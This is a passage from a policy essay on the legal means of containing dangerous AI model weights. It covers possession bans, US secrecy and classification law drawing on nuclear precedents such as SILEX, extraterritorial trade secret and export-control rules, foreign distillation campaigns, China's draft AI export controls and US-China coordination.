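Officials would also need a way to find the copies that remained. US law already bans possession of one kind of digital file, child sexual abuse material. Online services compare uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known ones and must report the material they find. These reports lead to many prosecutions, but the material still circulates through private and encrypted channels. Weights would be harder to recognise because a user can alter all of them slightly without making the model much worse. Police would generally need a warrant to search private computers for weights, and they would have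 little reason to seek one if the owner never shared the file.

Websites and cloud companies are easier for the government to reach. MacCarthy argues in a Tech Policy Press essay that mandatory safety reviews need a ban on models that fail them, and that the government could enforce the ban through Hugging Face and cloud providers. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would mostly stop legitimate companies and researchers.

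A trillion-weight model compressed to four bits per weight needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than a normal laptop has. Many people would have to rent a server from a company that could refuse to run the model, though a criminal group could buy its own server. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open models are small enough to run on a personal device. If a small model became dangerous, cloud companies could do little to control its use.

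If 100,000 people have copies of a model's weights and 99% of them obey the ban, 1,000 copies remain, and any holder can make more. Destroying 99% of the samples of a rare pathogen would remove most of the places from which someone could steal it, but one surviving copy of the weights on a foreign website is enough to supply everyone again.

Anthropic supports a government power to block dangerous releases, but says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Microsoft (2026), in a letter supporting open weights, concedes that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. This is a strong reason to examine a model before publication, but it also explains why a ban afterwards would work poorly.

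A late ban could still keep respectable companies from building on the model, make it harder for casual users to find, and let police arrest a suspect for possessing the weights before an attack took place. Prosecutors lacked that last option against Harris in 1995. These benefits would have to outweigh the loss to defenders and researchers, who are the people most likely to obey the ban.

### What possession rules add to ownership

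In case A, the federal crime of trade secret theft might not cover an employee who leaks a model because he thinks AI should be free, since he may not intend anyone to benefit economically. Under a possession rule, prosecutors would only have to prove that he, or a friend who received a copy, knowingly held or transferred the listed weights without authority.

The rule would also still apply after a leak. Weights can lose trade secret protection once they become generally known, but possessing them would remain a crime. The company would have to guard a listed model and report its theft even after the model stopped earning money. The rule would not recover hidden copies, and the 2001 anthrax letters suggest that security checks on employees would not stop every insider.

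The change is larger in case C, because the owner's consent would no longer make publication lawful. The company would have to show that its model did not belong on the list, and executives who published it anyway could go to prison. A laboratory that developed the same capability independently, as in case D, would face the same rule.

This works only if officials list the model before anyone uploads it. If they listed only models already found dangerous, a company could publish a new one before anyone had tested it. The law could instead treat every model above a computing threshold as listed until it passed its tests. For the largest models, the possession rule would then work much like approval before release, with the same risks of delay and error, but it would also bind the people who received a copy.

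## Classification and secrecy orders over private research

Secrecy law can cover training methods as well as model weights, because it forbids people to pass information to anyone who lacks permission to see it. A rule against possessing weights would not stop a company from publishing the method it used to train them. The main form of secrecy law is classification, in which the government declares information secret and penalizes people who disclose it. Most classified information in the United States comes from the government or its contractors, but two laws from the early Cold War also cover information that private people produced with their own money.

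### Ordinary classification

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs most official secrets. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* sets out the order's four conditions for classifying information:

- An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
- The US government owns the information, controls it, produced it or had someone else produce it.
- The information belongs to one of the order's categories.
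- The official has reason to expect that disclosure would damage national security.

The weights of a dangerous hacking model could well meet the last two conditions, since the categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security. But a private laboratory that trained the model with its own money owns and controls the weights, so the order does not cover them.

A contract can allow the government to classify a private laboratory's work. If the Defense Department pays a laboratory to train a version of its model on secret intelligence reports, the government can classify that version, and the engineers who work on it will need security clearances. The classification does not cover the laboratory's original model.

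The government can also classify what its own testers find. Under the June 2026 executive order, officials could therefore keep a model's hacking score secret while the company remained free to publish the model.

### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, explains that such information is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, without any official decision.

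The Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules also apply regardless of who came up with the information. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives the example of a private citizen who sketches a nuclear weapon on a napkin, which the government could claim a right to seize. Under the Act, people may have such ideas but may not share them with anyone who lacks clearance. Anyone who does so with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign country faces up to ten years in prison.

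In practice, officials do decide what stays secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed secret until the Energy Department's Director of Classification has considered it. The director starts from two lists, under which detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making nuclear material are normally secret, while basic science and most information about civilian reactors are normally open. The director then considers how widely known the information already is, whether it would help other countries or terrorists, and how publication would benefit the public. The director cannot classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

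As an extra safeguard for private research, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, in writing, and the department must announce the decision publicly, though it need not give details. Quist doubts that the Act leaves officials this much discretion, because the Act itself makes the information secret and gives them only the power to release it.

Officials have mostly relied on requests. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article about the hydrogen bomb and destroy 3,000 printed copies, and the magazine did so. In the 1960s it asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it, and all four agreed. Quist records only one lawsuit against a private party that refused to comply, the *Progressive* case of 1979.

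### Secrecy orders on patent applications

Szilard could keep his patent secret only after he found a government department willing to take it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government order inventors to keep their inventions secret even if they object.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens new applications and shows sensitive ones to defence agencies. According to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order if the head of an agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. The office then neither publishes the application nor grants a patent, even if it finds the invention patentable. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed every year without limit.

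Some secrecy orders mainly prevent unlawful exports and still let the inventor use the technology fairly widely. Others require the inventor to treat the application like any other classified document, and a general type covers the remaining cases. An inventor can ask for permission to show the invention to particular people, or ask the USPTO to change or lift the order, but a defence agency decides the request. The USPTO expects only about five requests a year to lift an order. An inventor who deliberately breaks an order faces up to two years in prison and can lose any claim to the patent.

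The Act also lets the inventor claim compensation for the damage the order causes and for any government use of the invention. If the two sides cannot agree on a sum, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. The loss is hard to prove because the inventor cannot show the invention to possible buyers to find out what they would pay.

Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, up from 5,915 four years earlier. In 2024 the government imposed 356 new orders, up from 45 in 2020, and lifted 40. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the new orders.

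Most of these orders cover inventions developed with government support rather than purely private work (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Between 2020 and 2024, private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders, and none in 2024, so the recent surge did not come from private research.

The Act would do little to contain AI models. It applies only to inventions in patent applications, and their weights are unlikely to qualify for a patent. A laboratory might apply to patent a new training method, but it could avoid a secrecy order by keeping the method a trade secret. A researcher who wanted to give the method away could post it online without applying for a patent.

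### The SILEX process

Natural uranium contains very little uranium-235, the type that reactors and some bombs need, and enrichment increases its share. In the 1990s the Australian company Silex Systems developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers, called SILEX. Laser Focus World's *Silex uranium-enrichment scheme may not be mature enough for practical use* explains that the laser is tuned to excite only the gas molecules that contain uranium-235. The American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to develop the process in 1996.

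In June 2001 the US government classified parts of SILEX as Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) is a few sentences long and does not identify the secret parts. Australia classified the technology too. According to Secrecy News, the owners did not contest the American decision.

A current and a former director of the Energy Department's classification office each remembered another time the government had classified private research under the Act. The current director remembered a different laser enrichment process, and the former director remembered fusion technology that KMS Fusion had developed in the early 1970s. Secrecy News had reported that there were no other cases, but later corrected itself.

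The owners kept their property rights and could still make money from the process. Laser Focus World's *Fuel-enrichment method garners GE contract* reports that Silex licensed the process to General Electric in 2006 for royalties of up to 12%. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing* describes how a General Electric venture obtained exclusive rights to the process, ran a test facility and got a licence for a commercial plant in North Carolina. In 2016 the venture agreed to buy more than 200,000 tonnes of leftover uranium from the Energy Department, according to *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*.

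The owners lost the freedom to publish the secret parts or show them to an engineer or investor without clearance. An AI company under a similar order could still sell hosted access to its model and license the weights to a cleared partner, but it could not do what the company in case C wants to do.

However, secrecy did not settle whether anyone should build the plant. Arms control groups, including the Federation of American Scientists, opposed the technology because it could help other countries make nuclear weapons, according to the federation's *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department*. The secrecy was also incomplete. The American nuclear laboratory at Los Alamos had explored the same idea decades before, and a Los Alamos paper openly described parts of the process after it was classified, according to the federation's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*.

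SILEX was also an easy case because its owners wanted to keep the process from competitors and needed a government licence to use it anyway. A company that had built its business on open weights would have much more reason to fight classification.

### From state ownership to private ownership under licence

In 1946 Congress went beyond secrecy and passed the first Atomic Energy Act, which put nuclear material under government ownership. The Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissile material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and every plant able to produce it in significant amounts. Private companies could work in these plants as contractors but could not own the material.

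The Act also barred patents on inventions useful only for producing fissile material or making atomic weapons. It cancelled existing patents of this kind, with compensation, and required inventors to report such inventions to the commission.

These rules left little room for a private nuclear industry. The 1954 Act let companies build and own reactors under licence, though the government still owned the fuel. It also allowed patents on ways of producing fissile material, but still banned them for inventions useful only in weapons. Quist describes a programme from 1955 that gave companies access to Restricted Data for civilian work. In 1964 Congress let companies own the fuel too, again under licence.

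Private ownership could return because the licences still controlled who held the material and how they guarded it. Congress has the same choice between government ownership and licensing for AI. If it copied the 1946 Act, the government would own the weights of every model above some threshold, and the laboratories would run them as contractors. Government ownership would let officials classify the weights under the ordinary executive order. But a licence that forbids publication would give the public much the same protection without the enormous expense of buying the models. It would also avoid the opportunities for misuse that would arise if the government were the sole owner of every powerful model.

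### What a secrecy law for AI would have to define

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research, including research outside the government. They would combine classification with approval regulation. Officials would review finished models before release, and researchers could publish sensitive findings only after the government declassified them. Congress would need to pass a new law. Mark and Scher also expect free-speech law to protect training algorithms more strongly than model weights, because people write and discuss algorithms, whereas weights are instructions to a machine.

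Weights are the easier of the two to define. Like a possession rule, the law could cover every model above a computing threshold, and any altered versions, until tests showed that the model was safe. The nuclear rules treat new information similarly.

The law would also have to settle whether the model's answers are secret. The nuclear rules protect anything that "contains or reveals" classified information. Enriched uranium reveals little about the lasers that enriched it, so the owners of SILEX could sell their product without giving away the process. But a model's answers can help a rival train a similar model, as in case B. If the law treated the answers as secret, the company could not sell hosted access at all. If the answers were not secret, distillers could continue to train on them.

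Training methods are much harder to define. The first draft of the 1946 Act left basic nuclear science open and restricted only the related technical information, but legislators found the two so hard to separate that they restricted both. AI has the same problem, because a better way to train a model for long tasks may help it repair software as well as attack it. The distinction in the current nuclear rules would not help much either, because the rules presume that mathematics and engineering are open, and most AI research is one or the other.

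A narrower law might cover only methods and data meant specifically to improve attacks, or techniques for removing a model's safeguards. This would leave most research open, but it would not cover general advances, which may contribute more to dangerous abilities.

The law would also need a way to end the secrecy. The 1946 Act let the commission release information only if this would not adversely affect national security. The 1954 Act changed the test to "undue risk", which let officials accept a small risk for the sake of industry and science. The Energy Department must review its classification guides at least every five years. A five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI, where a secret method might be obsolete within months.

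### The costs of secrecy

Engineers who work with classified information need security clearances, which can take months to get and normally go only to US citizens. A secrecy law could therefore remove foreign researchers from their own projects, as the June order against Anthropic threatened to do. The 1954 Act slightly reduced this sort of burden by allowing a more limited clearance for less sensitive information, but that would not help researchers who are ineligible for any clearance.

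Secrecy can also make dangerous work less safe. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, told its workers only what they needed for their own tasks. Quist reports that this rule caused a significant delay in at least one case and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In an AI laboratory, a similar rule could keep a model's testers from learning about a flaw that another team had found.

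Classification would prevent outsiders from checking the government's claims. If the government had classified the models and results, no outsider could have repeated Anthropic's tests of the Fable jailbreak, and the public would have had to trust the company and the officials. The nuclear rules forbid officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or restrain competition, but a violation is hard to prove without seeing the information.

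Classifying model weights would disrupt research less than classifying methods. Companies already keep their most valuable weights private, so most outside researchers never see them. Classifying methods could stop university researchers from discussing their work with colleagues abroad.

Restricted Data stays classified even if someone publishes it without permission, and people with clearance must not confirm whether it is accurate. The government can therefore keep restricting the information after a leak, whereas a trade secret owner can lose protection. But if a model's weights were classified this way and then leaked, these rules could stop the engineers who knew the model best from warning the public about what it could do.

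### Why some nuclear secrets lasted

One of the most successful nuclear secrets was a measurement of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. In 1940 American scientists found that it absorbs very few, which makes it a good material for slowing neutrons down so that a reactor's chain reaction can continue, and they withheld the result. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, a rarer material that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German programme might have been significantly different if its scientists had seen the American result.

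Only a few people knew this secret, they all agreed to keep it, and it needed to last only until the end of the war. The basic facts about fission were harder to keep secret because several laboratories could repeat the experiments. After Joliot's team published its results in 1939, the Americans gained little by withholding theirs. Even closely guarded information could be stolen. Soviet spies obtained details of the first plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a very similar one in 1949.

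Stopping research in one country also did not stop it elsewhere. After the four American companies gave up their centrifuge work, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands developed centrifuges together. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its nuclear weapons programme.

Mark and Scher point out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group is publicly known to have one. They suggest that secrecy may have indirectly helped limit the spread. But the difficulty of obtaining fissile material is probably a better explanation, since a bomb design is useless without the material and producing it takes a large industrial plant.

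The weights of a leading model resemble the graphite measurement in that few companies have them and nobody can work them out from published science. Secrecy could protect weights for as long as the holders cooperate and keep thieves out. Training methods are more like the basic facts about fission, because many skilled people are working on the same problems from the same published research. AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret, yet by mid-2026 the best open models were only months behind closed ones at hacking. Distillation may explain part of the short lag, but the lag still suggests that compulsory secrecy over methods would gain little extra time.

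AI also lacks an equivalent of fissile material once a model is trained, when it would help most. A rival who learns a secret training method still needs thousands of advanced chips to use it, so export controls on chips can limit the damage from some leaks. But a thief who takes finished weights needs far fewer chips to run them.

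## Reaching people and copies abroad

A government can normally enforce its laws only on its own territory. People can easily copy model weights across borders, and several of the strongest laboratories are in China. US trade secret law and US export controls both apply to some conduct abroad, but a foreign company can ignore them unless it has money, customers or suppliers that American officials can reach.

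### Trade secrets stolen in another country

Section 1837 of title 18 extends US trade secret law to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an American organisation, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States.

In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera Communications* (2024), a federal appeals court interpreted the requirement of an act in the United States broadly. In 2008 the Chinese radio maker Hytera had hired three engineers from Motorola in Malaysia. They took thousands of confidential files, including source code, and Hytera used them to build very similar radios. Most of this happened in Malaysia and China, and Hytera made most of its sales outside the United States. But it had promoted the radios at American trade shows, and the court held that this was enough to let Motorola claim Hytera's profits from sales around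 the world.

Trade secret law reached further abroad than copyright law in this case. The court upheld $135.8 million in compensation for the stolen secrets and another $271.6 million as punishment. But it told the trial judge to reduce Motorola's damages for copyright infringement, because US copyright law did not cover the foreign sales.

The ruling would help an AI company if a foreign rival stole its model and sold access to Americans. It would help less if the thief copied the weights at a data centre abroad and the rival had no American business, because there might then be no act in the United States. A rival that gave the model away would also have few profits to hand over.

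Collecting the money is a separate problem. Hytera's American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy a few months after the jury's verdict in 2020. A US court can seize property in the United States but needs a foreign court's help to seize it elsewhere. The United States and China have no treaty obliging them to enforce each other's civil judgments, though Chinese courts have occasionally enforced American ones. Courts in many countries also refuse to enforce damages meant as punishment, which made up two thirds of Motorola's trade secret award.

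A court has more power over a company that still wants American customers. When Hytera defied the trial judge's orders by pursuing a related case in Shenzhen, the judge banned it from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world and fined it $1 million a day. Hytera withdrew the Chinese case, and the appeals court suspended the penalties.

### Stopping imports

An owner that cannot reach a foreign thief may still be able to keep the thief's products out of the United States. Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 lets the US International Trade Commission block imports that involve unfair competition, including trade secret theft. The owner usually has to show that the imports injure or threaten an American industry.

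*TianRui v. International Trade Commission* (2011) concerned a secret process for making steel railway wheels. The American company Amsted had licensed the process to Chinese foundries. TianRui, another Chinese manufacturer, hired employees away from one of those foundries and learned the process. The theft took place entirely in China, but a federal appeals court let the commission block imports of TianRui's wheels because they were entering the American market.

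Customs officers enforce these orders at the border, so the owner does not have to find the foreign company's bank account. But an investigation typically takes well over a year, and the orders cover only physical goods. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a company in Pakistan had sent digital models of teeth to Texas over the internet. The appeals court held that the commission has power over "articles", meaning material things, and that these do not include data transmissions. The commission could perhaps exclude a robot that ran on stolen weights, but it could not stop anyone from downloading the weights.

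### Criminal charges and sanctions over stolen secrets

The government can respond to a foreign theft even if the owner does not sue. Prosecutors can charge foreigners abroad with economic espionage if someone committed an act in the United States that furthered the crime. Arresting someone in China is harder because it has no extradition treaty with the United States.

Prosecutors can sometimes have a suspect arrested when he travels. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal jet engine secrets, and extradited him to the United States in 2018. He received a 20-year sentence but returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

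The United States can impose sanctions without arresting anyone. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, requires the president to report each year on foreigners who knowingly carried out or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must pose a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The president must then impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on each company in the report, but can waive them in the national interest. The sanctions include freezing the company's American property, refusing export licences and barring American banks from lending to it.

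No court has to find first that a theft took place, so officials could decide that a distillation campaign was theft while judges were still undecided. That makes the evidence especially important. Fedasiuk (2026), a former State Department adviser, points out in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the evidence against Chinese laboratories has so far come from the American companies' own investigations. He wants CAISI or another independent body to verify such claims before the government punishes anyone.

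Economic espionage charges and these sanctions require a trade secret, so they do not apply to someone who downloads weights that the owner has published.

### How export controls apply outside the country

US export controls can still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. If a company in Malaysia buys American AI servers and then sells them to a company in China, the sale is a re-export and may need an American licence. The rules can also cover a foreign product that contains American parts. For most destinations, the controlled American parts must make up more than 25% of the product's value, but the threshold is lower for a few countries, and there is no minimum for certain sensitive items.

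The foreign direct product rule can also cover something made entirely abroad if its manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS expanded this rule to cut off Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which made Huawei's advanced chips in its own factories but with American tools, stopped supplying the chips.

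BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that need a licence to receive some or all items under US control. Officials from several departments decide by majority vote whom to add, and BIS often refuses the licences. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) notes that controls on particular users can apply even to American items that are not on the general control list. The Entity List can stop a laboratory from obtaining American chips and software, but not from giving its own products to others.

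The American rules could in principle apply to weights trained abroad on American-designed chips. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have covered some of these weights, unless their owner published them.

### Dependence on allies

These rules work best when other governments cooperate. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan added their own controls on other chipmaking equipment. If they had refused, the United States could have threatened companies that used American parts, but inspecting shipments would have been much harder.

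The European Union's dual-use regulation is narrower than the American rules. It covers exports from the EU, including software and technology sent electronically, and national authorities decide on licences. It generally does not apply when a buyer resells an item from one foreign country to another, and it has no equivalent of the American rule on deemed exports. A 2025 update added items such as quantum computers, but not the weights of general AI models. The regulation also excludes information and software in the public domain, so a French company's open-weight release would generally not be covered.

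Relying heavily on foreign controls can push customers elsewhere. An essay in Tech Policy Press warns that broad American restrictions could drive companies to countries with weaker rules and leave officials knowing less about where models end up. It adds that allies may build alternatives if they come to see American policy as unpredictable.

### What physical supply chains add

Advanced chips come from a few factories, which need specialised machines and regular supplies. Officials can count shipments, inspect data centres and refuse future sales. A laboratory that loses access to new chips keeps the ones it has, but it needs more as it trains larger models and serves more customers.

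China has the same kind of advantage in other materials. It refines about 91% of the rare earths used in magnets and makes 94% of permanent magnets, according to figures cited in a 2026 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. When China restricted some of these exports in April 2025, Western car makers soon ran into serious trouble. China now also has its own version of a re-export rule. In April 2026 MOFCOM, its commerce ministry, restricted seven EU organisations, including the arms manufacturer FN Herstal, and barred people overseas from passing them Chinese dual-use items.

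Someone with a copy of a model's weights needs no further shipments from the developer, and chip controls would do little to stop a single cyberattack.

People also evade controls on chips. Fedasiuk reports that Chinese laboratories have bought computing power through shell companies in Southeast Asia. But smugglers have to obtain and move every chip, whereas a single leak of a model's weights can supply everyone.

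### An employee takes the weights overseas

Suppose that in case A the employee copies the weights in California on Friday and lands in Shanghai on Saturday. The copying took place in the United States, so American trade secret law clearly applies. Within days, the company could get an emergency order binding the employee and any recipient under the court's authority. But federal officers could not seize a server in Shanghai.

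The company would do better if the employee had gone to Germany or Japan. Both countries protect trade secrets, and their courts can issue urgent orders. China's law protects trade secrets too, but the company would have to persuade a Chinese court to act against a theft that might benefit China's AI industry.

American prosecutors could file charges quickly but might then have to wait years for the employee to travel somewhere that would extradite them. BIS could put a laboratory that received the weights on the Entity List within weeks. This would hurt a laboratory that needed new American chips, but it might not stop it from running the stolen model on chips it already had.

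The employee may also have committed an export offence, but this is less certain because BIS has removed model weights from its control list. The theft charge does not depend on that list.

In almost every version of this case, the best opportunity to contain the model is before the weights leave the company's network.

### A foreign laboratory distils through proxy accounts

In the foreign version of case B, a laboratory in China uses resellers to query a model hosted in the United States. The model's owner can act fastest, by closing the accounts the same day it detects them. It can also sue a reseller that has American bank accounts. A lawsuit against the laboratory would face the doubts about whether distillation is theft. Fedasiuk also notes that no court is likely to make Moonshot pay for copying Anthropic's model. He contrasts this with Anthropic, which was within reach of an American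 court and paid $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had trained on pirated books.

The US government hardened its position in 2026. In June, Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run the largest distillation campaign against Anthropic so far. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and said officials were finding watermarks from American models in Chinese ones. The next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Fable without being caught.

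Fedasiuk lists three main tools against these laboratories: the Entity List, sanctions under emergency economic powers, and limits on their use of American cloud services. Officials could use any of them within weeks if they already had the evidence. Sanctions could deter laboratories that want American investors or Western business customers. Fedasiuk also recommends listing the middlemen in other countries, as BIS already does with companies that help smuggle chips.

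The Entity List alone has not prevented distillation. BIS added Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI and the GLM models, in January 2025, but in September 2026 American agencies accused Z.AI and other companies of distilling American models. The listing restricts exports to Zhipu, and it is doubtful whether answering a question through a hosted model is an export. Fedasiuk expects tougher sanctions to make distillation slower and more expensive, but not to stop a determined laboratory.

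Like Sokhansanj, he would punish the fraud and leave distillation itself legal. Any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data, so a general ban would be almost impossible to enforce. He also thinks Washington exaggerates how much distillation has helped Chinese laboratories, since DeepSeek's main advance with its R1 model came from its own work on reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results. If he is right, successful sanctions would slow Chinese laboratories but would not keep their models behind for long.

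Congress has considered legislation aimed at foreign companies that extract the abilities of American models. No such bill is known to have become law by early December 2026. In a November report, the Republican chairs of two House committees also recommended new penalties for illicit extraction.

### A foreign laboratory trains and publishes its own model

Suppose a laboratory in China develops a dangerous model by itself and publishes the weights. This combines cases C and D. The laboratory has stolen no secret, so an American company has nothing to sue over. It has exported nothing from the United States, and nobody who downloads the weights needs an American licence to receive them from China.

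Chip controls could delay the laboratory before it trains the model. After publication, the United States can restrict the model's use at home by barring government agencies from using it and forbidding contractors to include it in their products. The Commerce Department has a separate power to block technology from foreign adversaries that poses an undue risk to national security. It used this power in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The ban also cut off the regular updates that Kaspersky's customers depended on, but a downloaded model can keep working without contact with its developer.

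For the House chairs' report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months studying why American companies use these models. They took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies wanted models that were cheap and easy to adapt. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they used the Chinese models for customer support, coding and taking inventory.

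The chairs compare the situation to Huawei's telecommunications equipment. Small American carriers kept buying it after a House committee warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to create a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs think models could be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, also sees a parallel with Huawei and argues that China gives away the weights to sell the services around them.

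The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, tracking where companies use them, and supporting American alternatives. Fedasiuk would require AI services to disclose which model they are built on. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a milder bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. According to an essay in Tech Policy Press, some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on the Chinese models in retaliation for the alleged distillation.

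Most of these proposals address American companies' dependence on Chinese technology and would do much less about criminals who use Chinese models. The chairs cite reports that hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The hackers reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banning American companies from using the model would not have prevented this.

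The danger may also be growing. Zhipu published its newest open-weight model while on the Entity List. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American laboratory reported in September that the model could build complete attacks on software about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

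The remaining options are support for defenders and competition from safer models. Hedlin argues that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and that developing safer ones should be an American priority. Businesses might switch to a good American model, but a criminal could still choose the most dangerous model.

### China's controls on its own models

Only the Chinese government could readily stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing its weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has both legal and informal ways to do so. He infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

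China has good reasons to allow these releases, which win its companies international attention and put Chinese technology into products around the world. But in his July speech on AI, President Xi Jinping called for security and control as well as encouraging open source. Webster doubts that the government would restrict models mainly out of fear of domestic dissidents, because it already monitors the internet closely. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason.

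CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. The strictest option was to bar public release.

On October 16, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The catalogue has one list of technologies that nobody may export and another of technologies that need a licence, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* explains. AI that generates and alters malicious code would go on the prohibited list, and AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence, according to the commerce ministry's answers to reporters in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

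Some of the proposals cover models directly. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data. According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), models with more than 2 trillion parameters would be restricted. The Wire China (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which is above this threshold.

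However, the draft is lenient on open release. It excludes technology that is already public, including Kimi K3's weights. A company that wanted to open-source a restricted model would get an automatic licence, which the ministry says would let it export almost as soon as it files. The CNAS essay *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* calls the draft a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open models. It is a potential shift mainly because filing would give officials notice of a release, and they could later make the licence harder to get. It is less clear what would happen to an open model that contained technology on the prohibited list.

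The draft also differs from the American order against Anthropic. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover installing restricted models abroad but exclude access through websites, apps and APIs, so answering a foreigner's question would not count as an export. A Chinese company that ran a restricted model on its own cloud servers overseas could get an automatic licence.

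This approach fits how technology moves, but it would do little to contain a dangerous model whose owner wanted to publish it. China, like the United States, has so far left a large exception for publication.

Public comment on the draft closed on November 15, and no final version is known to have appeared by early December. Meanwhile, companies must register certain transfers before making them. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) lists sales of intellectual property to foreigners, licences for use abroad and changes that put a technology under foreign control, and the ministry can also require registration in other cases.

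### Agreements between governments

Each government can act most effectively against laboratories in its own country, so containing a dangerous model may require several governments to act together. They could agree to test models before anyone publishes the weights, or to block the release of models above a certain level of hacking ability.

Suppose the United States and China each have a laboratory with an equally dangerous model. Publishing it would earn a country $10 billion. Once either model is public, criminals would cause $12 billion of damage in each country, and a second model would add no further damage. With these invented figures, the result for one country is:

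| | The other country holds back | The other country publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | $0 | –$12 billion |
| **It publishes** | –$2 billion | –$2 billion |

Each country does best to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. If it expects the other to publish, it does better to publish too, because it will suffer the damage anyway. An agreement can help by giving each government a reason to trust the other. But if one government thinks the damage will be only $8 billion, it will expect to gain from publishing no matter what the other does. The two governments therefore have to agree about the danger as well as trust each other.

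AsiaOne reports that the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026 and a channel for communicating about incidents. They had also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. China's commerce ministry says it wants to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. Neither these agreements nor the ministry's statement commits either country to withhold a model.

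The Wassenaar Arrangement, an older group whose 42 members coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, shows some of the difficulties. The agreement is not legally binding, and each member decides which licences to grant. The group makes decisions by consensus, which is hard to reach because Russia is a member. China is not a member, but a new agreement on dangerous models would need China from the beginning because so many of the strongest open models come from there.

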